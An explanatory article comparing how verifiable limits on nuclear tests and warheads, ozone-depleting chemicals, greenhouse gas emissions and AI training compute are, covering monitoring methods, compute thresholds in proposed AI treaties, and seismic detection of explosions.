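# How verifiable are warheads, ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gas emissions and AI training?

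## What has to be seen to verify an agreement

Verification means judging whether the parties to an agreement keep it. States verify limits on weapons, industrial chemicals and, more loosely, greenhouse gas emissions, and researchers have begun to ask how states might verify limits on advanced artificial intelligence. The judgment relies on monitoring, which means collecting information about what a party does from sources such as satellite photographs, air samples, customs records and counts of missiles at a base.

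How much monitoring can reveal depends on what the agreement limits. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away. But carbon dioxide from a power station mixes with the carbon dioxide already in the air, and a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy onto a disk. Observability means how easily others can detect and measure what an agreement limits, with or without the owner's help.

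### The four regimes

Nuclear weapons have the longest record. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the agreement took more than eight years of effort and involved complex technical problems of verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT), but the limit did not enter into force until December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all tests. It has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states'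 refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it cannot enter into force until 44 particular states ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

The two largest nuclear powers also limited the weapons themselves. According to the Arms Control Association, talks that began in November 1969 produced two agreements by May 1972, one of which capped missile defenses. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Limiting nuclear weapons systems* lists later treaties from 1979, 1987, 1991 and 1993. The most recent treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. It expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*,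 reports that Russia promised to keep to the old limits only as long as the United States does. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), a critical editorial, reports that no negotiations are under way in any format.

Most other states promised never to make nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts only ten states that have made no such promise under this or a regional treaty.

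The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Governments first agreed to cut production and consumption in steps, then agreed to end most of both, with later deadlines for developing countries. Every member state of the United Nations has joined. The limits apply to calculated consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports, weighted by harm to ozone. They do not apply to gas that leaks from old refrigerators. Each government reports the figures for its own country.

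States have tried two kinds of agreement to limit greenhouse gases. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries agreed to binding ceilings on their emissions, though the United States never ratified it, and developing countries took on no ceilings. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target and must report on its progress, but is not legally required to meet the target. The main evidence under both agreements is the emissions inventory, which is a state's own estimate of its emissions. The state calculates it from activity statistics (tons of coal burned, head of cattle) and emission factors (how much gas each ton or each cow gives off).

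International limits on AI have been proposed, but none is in force. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a limit on the computation used to train one model and a limit on the capacity of a data center, a building that houses thousands of AI chips. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. An agreement might also cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The political outlook is currently poor. According to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*, President Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Eight days earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a press report that the three countries were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, but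 such a commitment would not cover training.

### The verifier's tasks

Verifying an agreement takes much the same steps in roughly the same order, whatever the agreement limits. The first step is to choose a quantity to limit. Governments want to avoid nuclear war or a hotter climate, but nobody can inspect for either, so negotiators pick something measurable that is closely tied to the danger, such as the yield of an explosion, the number of missiles on launchers, tons of a chemical, or perhaps the FLOP used in AI training. A poor choice undermines every later step, because a party can stay within the limit and still do the harm.

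States can also use their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors to observe from beyond the border, without the other side's cooperation. Diplomats call these sensors national technical means, and some treaties protect their use. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses against interfering with such sensors and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. For AI, Wasil and colleagues think that heat and electricity use could reveal a large data center, but they note that an owner might hide it by putting it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

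Outside observation is seldom enough to verify an agreement, so many agreements require the parties to declare what they have to the other members or to an agency. Inspectors can visit a declared site and compare what they find with the declaration. Checking that the declaration leaves nothing out is much harder, because it means searching a whole country for something that may not exist. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared plants and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections, and governments then gave the inspectors far stronger powers.

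Verifiers can narrow the search by watching producers. Usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, so the IAEA tracks the material. A limited number of chemical companies made CFCs, and a handful of plants make the most advanced AI chips. When there are so few producers, a verifier can check what leaves each factory. Under the 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every departing truck. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

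The inspectors were at Votkinsk because Moscow had agreed to let them in, and getting such consent is a separate task. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place the inspected state controls. Inspectors can learn things that a satellite cannot show, but access that proves compliance can also expose secrets a rival could use, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods for verifying AI agreements by how much consent each one needs. Five need no consent from the suspected state, three need access to data centers, chip factories or AI companies, and two need special functions in the chips, which may take further research to develop.

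The detection delay is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by others. A verifier wants it to be shorter than the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to acquire the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. Delays differ widely between regimes. According to *Overview of the verification regime*, published by the test-ban organization CTBTO, member states had the location, magnitude, time and depth of North Korea's declared nuclear tests within two hours. Industrialized countries submit their emissions inventories more than a year after the end of the year they cover.

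Verification is adequate when the parties are willing to accept the remaining risk of undetected cheating, so the standard is political. It rises with the stakes and is stricter for warheads, a few of which could destroy cities, than for refrigerant, where a few hidden tons do little damage. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each nuclear type (nonproliferation, arms limits, test bans). This record is good but limited, because only a few serious attempts at cheating under those systems have come to light and any undiscovered violations would not be counted.

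### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The test-ban network shows how these three differ. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and over 90 percent of them already operate. The stations record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Staff in Vienna screen the recordings and send the results to member states. All of this is monitoring. Verification begins when a government decides from the results whether an event was a forbidden test. If the treaty were in force, a government in doubt could ask the suspected state for an explanation, due within 48 hours, and could request an on-site inspection. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, and both deny it, but neither procedure is available because the treaty is not in force.

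Enforcement is how the other parties respond once they believe a violation has occurred, such as by imposing sanctions, restricting trade, withdrawing or matching the violator's build-up. It requires political will, which better sensors do not provide. Sometimes states are unwilling even to accuse a suspected violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to call for challenge inspections, which one member demands of another, when the suspect is backed by a great power. They therefore propose that, for AI, anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically. Wasil and colleagues use "verify" to mean detecting non-compliance and leave the question of how to respond to future research.

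Enforcement also depends on monitoring. Russia has promised to keep to the New START limits for as long as the United States does. This is a limited form of enforcement, because Russia could respond to an American build-up with its own. But the treaty has expired, ending each side's right to short-notice inspections and regular data exchanges, so Russia must now judge the number of American weapons largely from outside the country.

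### Missed violations and false alarms

A verifier can miss a violation, or raise a false alarm about a party that has done nothing wrong. If it requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

Because most parties comply most of the time, false alarms are a bigger problem than a test's accuracy would suggest. Suppose that 1 site in 1,000 is in violation, and that a test catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent. Among 20,000 sites there are 20 violators, of which the test catches 19. There are also 19,980 innocent sites, of which it flags 999. The verifier now has 1,018 alarms and fewer than 2 in 100 are real. In general, if *p* is the share of sites in violation, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

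*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995) ≈ 0.019.

Inspectors can use such an alarm to decide where to look next, but not as proof of a violation. If they apply a second test of the same quality to the 1,018 flagged sites, about 18 violators and 50 innocent sites remain, so roughly one in four of the sites still flagged is a violator. After a third test the share is close to nine in ten, but 3 of the original 20 violators have slipped through. The arithmetic assumes that the tests fail independently, and a competent cheat will try to defeat them all the same way. The follow-up also takes staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. At one visit each, a thousand false alarms would use up a third of that.

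Another remedy is to keep innocent activity from looking like a violation. The test-ban organization asks states to give voluntary notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so that analysts do not mistake a large mining blast for a nuclear test. There is less scope for this with AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding the chips is therefore not enough to establish a violation.

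### The four objects compared

| Object | Physical signature | Number of sites | Who holds the data | What a violator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and tests | Strong for an explosion (shock waves, sound, radioactive particles); faint for a stored warhead | Over 1,300 facilities under IAEA checks; a test could take place almost anywhere | Governments and their militaries; test-ban sensor data go to all member states | Military power, possibly decisive |
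| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Traces in the air that laboratories can measure worldwide | Few producing plants; a vast number of old appliances | Chemical companies and customs offices | Cheaper production and illegal sales |
| Greenhouse gases | Gas in the air, hard to separate from natural sources and from neighbors' emissions | Millions of chimneys, vehicles, farms and wells | Companies and national statistical offices | Savings on fuel and equipment, while the whole world shares the damage |
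| AI chips, data centers and model weights | Large buildings, heat and electricity use; almost nothing for a copied file | Few advanced chip plants, many data centers, any number of copies of the weights | Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers | A lead in a technology with both military and commercial uses |

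## Choosing a quantity to limit

Negotiators seldom find a quantity that is both easy to measure and closely tied to the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful AI thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Each of the older treaties made the same compromise by limiting a proxy that leaves out part of the harm.

### Explosions and launchers

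A stored warhead is small and gives off little that a distant sensor can detect, so neither superpower could count the other's stockpile. Each could detect many of the other's explosions and photograph its missile silos, so the treaties limited explosions and silos instead. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), seismologists in 1963 could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have required inspections on the ground. Khrushchev had proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A later cap limited yield to 150 kilotons, but yield is only loosely related to a weapon's quality, so designers could keep improving warheads with smaller tests.

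To limit the weapons themselves, the two governments first counted launchers, meaning missile silos and the launch tubes of submarines. A 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers but didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States had 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles. By the late 1970s, 550 of them held a missile with three warheads and the other 504 held a missile with one. The same silos then held 550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads, about double the earlier number.

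Later treaties narrowed this gap by assigning a number of warheads to each type of launcher:

counted warheads = sum over all types of (launchers of that type × warheads assigned to each)

The warhead count is only as accurate as the number assigned to each missile, which inspectors had to compare with real missiles. It also leaves out warheads in storage.

### Calculated consumption

Nobody can meter the gas that leaks from every refrigerator, so the Montreal Protocol limits the supply of new chemical instead. For each substance, the full formula also subtracts destruction and feedstock use:

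calculated consumption = (production − destruction − feedstock use + imports − exports) × ozone-depletion potential

A chemical's ozone-depletion potential is the damage one ton of it does to the ozone layer compared with one ton of CFC-11, a common refrigerant and foaming gas. Feedstock is a chemical that a factory converts into another product. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tons of CFC-113, a solvent with a potential of 0.8. It uses 300 tons as feedstock for plastics, destroys 50, imports 100 and exports 250. That leaves 500 tons, which count as 400 when multiplied by 0.8. The government adds this to the figures for similar chemicals and compares the total with the country's limit.

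The formula excludes the 300 tons of feedstock, although a little of it escapes before the factory converts it, and those losses grow as the plastics industry grows. Also, a ton sold in 1990 counted under the formula in 1990 but may leak in 2020, so a country can truthfully report zero consumption while its old refrigerators and insulating foams are still emitting. Still, most gas that is used and not destroyed eventually reaches the air, so cutting supply reduces the harm after a delay.

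### Carbon dioxide equivalent

To add different gases together, governments multiply the activity statistics and emission factors in their inventories by a third number:

emissions = activity × emission factor × global warming potential

A gas's global warming potential is the warming caused by one ton of it compared with one ton of carbon dioxide, usually over 100 years. A power station that burns a million tons of coal a year, at 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide per ton, emits 2.4 million tons. A million dairy cows that each belch 0.1 tons of methane a year emit 100,000 tons. Current reporting gives methane a potential of 28, so the herd counts for 2.8 million tons of carbon dioxide, more than the power station. In the Kyoto Protocol's first round, governments used a value of 21, which would have put the herd below the power station, at 2.1 million tons. Over 20 years, methane's value is about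 84.

The amount of coal burned is a close stand-in for the harm, because nearly all the carbon in coal ends up in the air. Estimates of methane leaks are less reliable, because the emission factor for gas wells is an average. A stuck valve can release many times the average without changing the reported total, and a company that repairs its valves may get no credit for it. Governments can also subtract the carbon that their forests absorb, but the amount depends on assumptions about how the trees grow, and a fire can release that carbon again.

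### Training compute

The danger of an AI model lies in what it can do, which is hard to write into a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. They settled on training compute as "an available proxy":

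training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is a chip's rated number of operations per second. Utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is below 100 percent because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization performs 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 30 days it performs about 10^25 FLOP.

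An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates of a run still has to guess the utilization to estimate its compute. Scher and colleagues write that a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take around one week, which is true only if the chips run at their full rated speed. At 40 percent utilization, it would take 18 days.

The parties would also have to agree on what to count. Chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The MIRI draft therefore counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the total by changing the number format. Counting is also difficult because new models often build on old ones. Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance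 of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. If an agreement counted only the last step, the total would leave out much of the computation behind a model. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

### Thresholds in current proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds compute thresholds in four. These are the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a global "pause button," Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the cluster of 10,000 H100s.

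| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | License or monitoring above (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP per second) | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 8 years |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year, so the gap is about four years of growth at the current rate. Domestic rules set thresholds within the same range but ban nothing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which developers take on extra duties, and an American reporting threshold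 of 10^26 FLOP, since revoked.

Many existing models were trained with more compute than the MIRI limit allows. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they wanted a safety margin to allow for better algorithms.

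A low limit is safer but harder to verify. In a year, a violator could reach 10^27 FLOP with about 80,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, but would need only about 80 to reach 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detection becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100s. To address this, the MIRI draft requires monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

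The caps on speed are easier to check, because inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips calculated or for how long. They can also be stricter. Under *A Narrow Path*, the fastest permitted cluster would equal about 10,000 H100s, and even at full rated speed it would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations.

### How long a threshold lasts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year, and a dangerous model today needs *R* FLOP while the ban is at *T*, the time until someone can train that model legally is

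years = log(*R* / *T*) / log(*g*)

Much depends on *g*, and estimates of it differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023, estimated it at about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also based on research from 2024.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore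 fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate of *k* is weak because it rests on only three families of models, all made by Meta. Depending on which family is used, this yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result is driven by a few large models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor algorithms with extra compute. When a more efficient model matches a wasteful one, algorithms seem to have improved more than they have. The objection weakens the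 figure as a measure of scientific progress, but less so as a warning to negotiators, because if they base a limit on a wasteful model, the compute needed to match it could fall quickly.

At the low end, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and obtained about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. His figure is a less direct guide to training because he wanted to know how cheaply AI systems could do research, and so relied mainly on the cost of running models.

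| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time to use up a tenfold margin | Time to use up a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3× | *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, low | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | MIRI, high | 7 months | 13 months |

On any of these estimates, a fixed threshold with a tenfold margin lasts less than three years. The parties could keep lowering it, and the MIRI draft lets a technical body do so, subject to an American or Chinese veto. But each reduction means verifiers must find smaller clusters. If the threshold falls threefold each year, the number of chips that could reach it in a year drops from 80 to 9 after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the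 design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

These rates come from years in which developers could use as much compute as they could buy. A cap might slow progress by keeping them from the large training runs where new methods might help most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many improvements help mainly in such runs. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for the field over a decade. But even the lowest proposed ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred million times higher, so most known improvements would still work below it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms at fixed training compute would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with a recent total of 0.55. By that estimate, capability would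 still grow at about half its recent pace under a cap on compute alone.

For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their draft covers algorithms and the selection and generation of training data. Including data may prove important, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most of the gains.

### Computing spent after training

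A limit on training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a finished model performs each time someone uses it. Users can often get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari finds that the European, American and British thresholds all ignore this. He illustrates the loophole with hypothetical numbers: a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass might take perhaps only 10^24 if the model does more computation during use.

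*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both, with a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If the measure gives training and inference equal weight, a hundredfold increase in inference offsets a hundredfold cut in training. The proposal describes the measure as imperfect. It would also be much harder to verify than training alone, because training ends before a model's release, while inference continues wherever someone has a copy of the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

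The size of this loophole depends on how much inference a dangerous task requires. Barnett notes that a task requiring thousands of chips may be feasible only in large clusters that inspectors already monitor for training. If a few chips are enough, verifiers would have to watch very small clusters too. In that case, he concludes, preventing the training of such a model would be far cheaper for governments than controlling its use.

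## Detecting nuclear explosions from a distance

A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground, air or water, and often releases light and radioactive material. Foreign instruments can detect most tests from these signals. Very small explosions, which are the subject of the current accusations, are harder to detect.

### Seismic waves

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock in every direction. The push travels as a compressional wave, or P-wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock along its path and reaches a seismometer first. Shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side, arrive next, followed by surface waves, which roll along the ground.

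Wind, surf and traffic constantly shake the ground, which can make a distant test hard to detect. Many stations therefore combine the recordings of several seismometers, so that the signal adds up while the noise partly cancels. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of instruments, so sixteen give at best a fourfold gain. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the test-ban organization's data center in Vienna searches the recordings. A computer compares the average strength of the shaking over a short window with the average over a longer one, and marks a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Then it looks for detections at different stations that could have come from one source. A valid event needs first P-waves at three or more stations, according to *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026),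 and the differences in arrival time show where it happened. Human analysts review the computer's list, which supplies about 60 percent of the events in their final bulletin. They find the rest by other means.

Next, they have to tell explosions from earthquakes. They can rule out many events by depth, because nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometers down. The waves also differ. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear and surface waves, while an explosion puts more of its energy into P-waves. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) compared a Norwegian station's recordings of an earthquake and a large Chinese test of May 1992, whose yield (explosive force) Sokolova gives as 660 kilotons. The two had similar P-wave magnitudes, but the earthquake's surface waves were far larger.

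Surface waves from a small explosion are often too weak to measure far away. In those cases, seismologists compare P-waves with shear waves at closer stations. This comparison is less reliable with only one station, because an earthquake sends strong shear waves in some directions and weak ones in others.

### Radioactive material, sound and light

A large chemical explosion produces much the same seismic waves as a small nuclear one, but radioactive debris can distinguish them. In September 1949, American aircraft collected debris over the Pacific from the first Soviet test, five days after the explosion and before Moscow announced it.

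Today's stations draw air through filters that catch radioactive particles, and some also measure xenon gas. The ground traps most of the particles from an underground test, but xenon hardly reacts with rock and can seep out through cracks. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of any xenon-135 in nine hours, so their ratio helps date the explosion if a station collects the gas soon enough. Meteorologists run weather models backward to estimate where the gas came from. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, which can cause false alarms.

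Detecting radioactive gas without a matching seismic signal can lead to a long dispute over whether a nuclear test took place. In May 2010, stations in South Korea and Japan picked up xenon and other fission products. Some scientists thought they had leaked from a small, muffled North Korean test. Seismologists later found a tiny seismic event near the country's test site, but disagreed about whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

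An explosion in the atmosphere also produces infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, which can travel thousands of kilometers. Arrays of sensitive pressure gauges record it, as they did when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. Sound carries even better in the ocean, where a layer of water keeps it from spreading up or down. Eleven underwater and island stations are therefore enough to monitor most of the world's oceans.

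Satellites can detect a nuclear explosion in the air by its light, which comes in two flashes. The first lasts about a thousandth of a second, until the shock wave becomes opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave cools, it turns transparent again, and a longer flash follows. The United States launched its first Vela satellites in October 1963 to detect explosions in space by their X-rays and other radiation, and later models could also detect the double flash. In September 1979, one of them recorded a double flash over the far southern ocean. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts thought it was, and the question is still disputed. American navigation satellites now carry similar detectors, but other countries cannot check the data for themselves because the system belongs to the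 United States.

### From magnitude to yield

For explosions in hard rock, seismologists use a relation between the magnitude *m*, measured from P-waves, and the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

The logarithm is to base 10. For a 1-kiloton test it is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. For a 150-kiloton test it is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 1.63, or about 6.1. Waves are ten times larger for each whole unit of magnitude, so the larger test shakes a distant seismometer about 40 times as hard as the smaller one.

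A state can weaken the seismic waves by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and cracks the rock around it when it explodes. In a big enough cavity, the gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently. The United States tried this in 1966 with a test called Sterling, in a Mississippi salt dome where an earlier nuclear test had left a cavity. The Soviet Union also ran decoupling experiments.

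Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 report by the American National Academies of Sciences, which gives the strongest muffling on record as a factor of 70, in salt. In other rock, the report expected a factor of 20 to 40. Long cavities shaped like tunnels are less effective, and Kitov gives a factor of only 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in them. If the factor of 70 applies to yield, a 1-kiloton test looks like one of 0.014 kilotons, or 14 tons:

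*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log (1/70) = 4.45 − 1.38 ≈ 3.1

Seismologists often apply the factor to the size of the waves instead, which lowers the magnitude by log 70, or 1.85, to 2.6. The table below uses the first method.

| Explosion | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons, packed in hard rock | 150 kilotons | 6.1 |
| 1 kiloton, packed in hard rock | 1 kiloton | 4.45 |
| 1 kiloton, in a rock cavity (factor 20 to 40) | 25 to 50 tons | 3.2 to 3.5 |
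| 1 kiloton, in a salt cavity (factor 70) | 14 tons | 3.1 |

Hiding a test this way takes a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that the cavity for a 1-kiloton test would need a radius of about 20 meters, which means removing some 33,500 cubic meters of rock, enough to fill thirteen Olympic swimming pools. A 10-kiloton test needs about ten times the volume. Satellites may detect the rubble, and Kitov notes that gas can still escape through cracks in hard rock, which would reveal even a quiet test. Thick salt seals better, but a state needs suitable deposits. The state also cannot know beforehand exactly how well the cavity will muffle the explosion.

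### What each treaty could cover

The 1963 treaty banned tests where instruments could already detect them. Explosions in the air spread debris around the world, and underwater ones could be heard across an ocean. Tests in space were the hardest of the three to detect, so the United States built the Vela satellites.

Underground tests were the exception, and the two sides argued about how many inspections would make up for the weakness of seismology. As Daley recounts, the Soviet offer of three a year and the American demand for seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and inspections gave each side an opportunity to spy. Decoupling made agreement harder. Opponents of a complete ban assumed that a cheat would find ideal geology and leave no other trace, while supporters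 stressed how difficult the method was and what a state risked if it was caught. The superpowers therefore kept testing underground for almost three decades.

By 1974 seismologists could easily detect an underground test of 150 kilotons, the limit the United States and the Soviet Union chose that year, but they had difficulty measuring its yield. The United States had calibrated its yield estimates on its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that carries the waves better. A Soviet test therefore registered roughly 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than an American test of the same yield.

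That is enough to make a legal test look like a serious violation. Suppose that the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons and distant stations record magnitude 6.1. An analyst who uses Nevada's calibration will overestimate the yield by a factor of

10^(0.3/0.75) to 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 2.5 to 3.4

and will report between 380 and 510 kilotons. The American government did correct for part of the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction too small. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the limit. Its critics replied that the Soviet tests fitted a limit of 150 kilotons once analysts allowed for the rock.

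Each government agreed to let the other measure one of its tests at close range. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada, and in September American scientists went to Semipalatinsk. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without any assumption about how seismic waves travel. Both bombs yielded between 100 and 150 kilotons, yet distant stations recorded magnitudes of about 5.5 for the American test and about 6 for the Soviet one, which supported the critics. The Soviet test gave seismologists a measured yield at that site to calibrate against, though one test could not establish the yield of every earlier Soviet explosion. In 1990 the two governments added rules for on-site yield measurement to the 1974 treaty before it entered into force.

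Meanwhile, seismologists from East, West and neutral countries were preparing for a complete test ban. The Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva in 1976 and, as Daley describes, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the 1996 treaty's verification system. Its members ran three large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data and tried to produce a common list of events. Negotiators could therefore start with methods that scientists had already tested.

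Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. They ended in August 1996 without the unanimity the negotiating conference required, according to *30 years later*, an article by an anti-nuclear campaigner (Hall, 2026). Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including ones too small for the monitoring network to detect.

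Governments also disagree about what counts as an explosion. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that the treaty has no agreed definition and that the United States has championed the strict reading. Two governments could therefore accept the same measurements of a very low-yield test and still disagree about whether it was legal.

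### The international network

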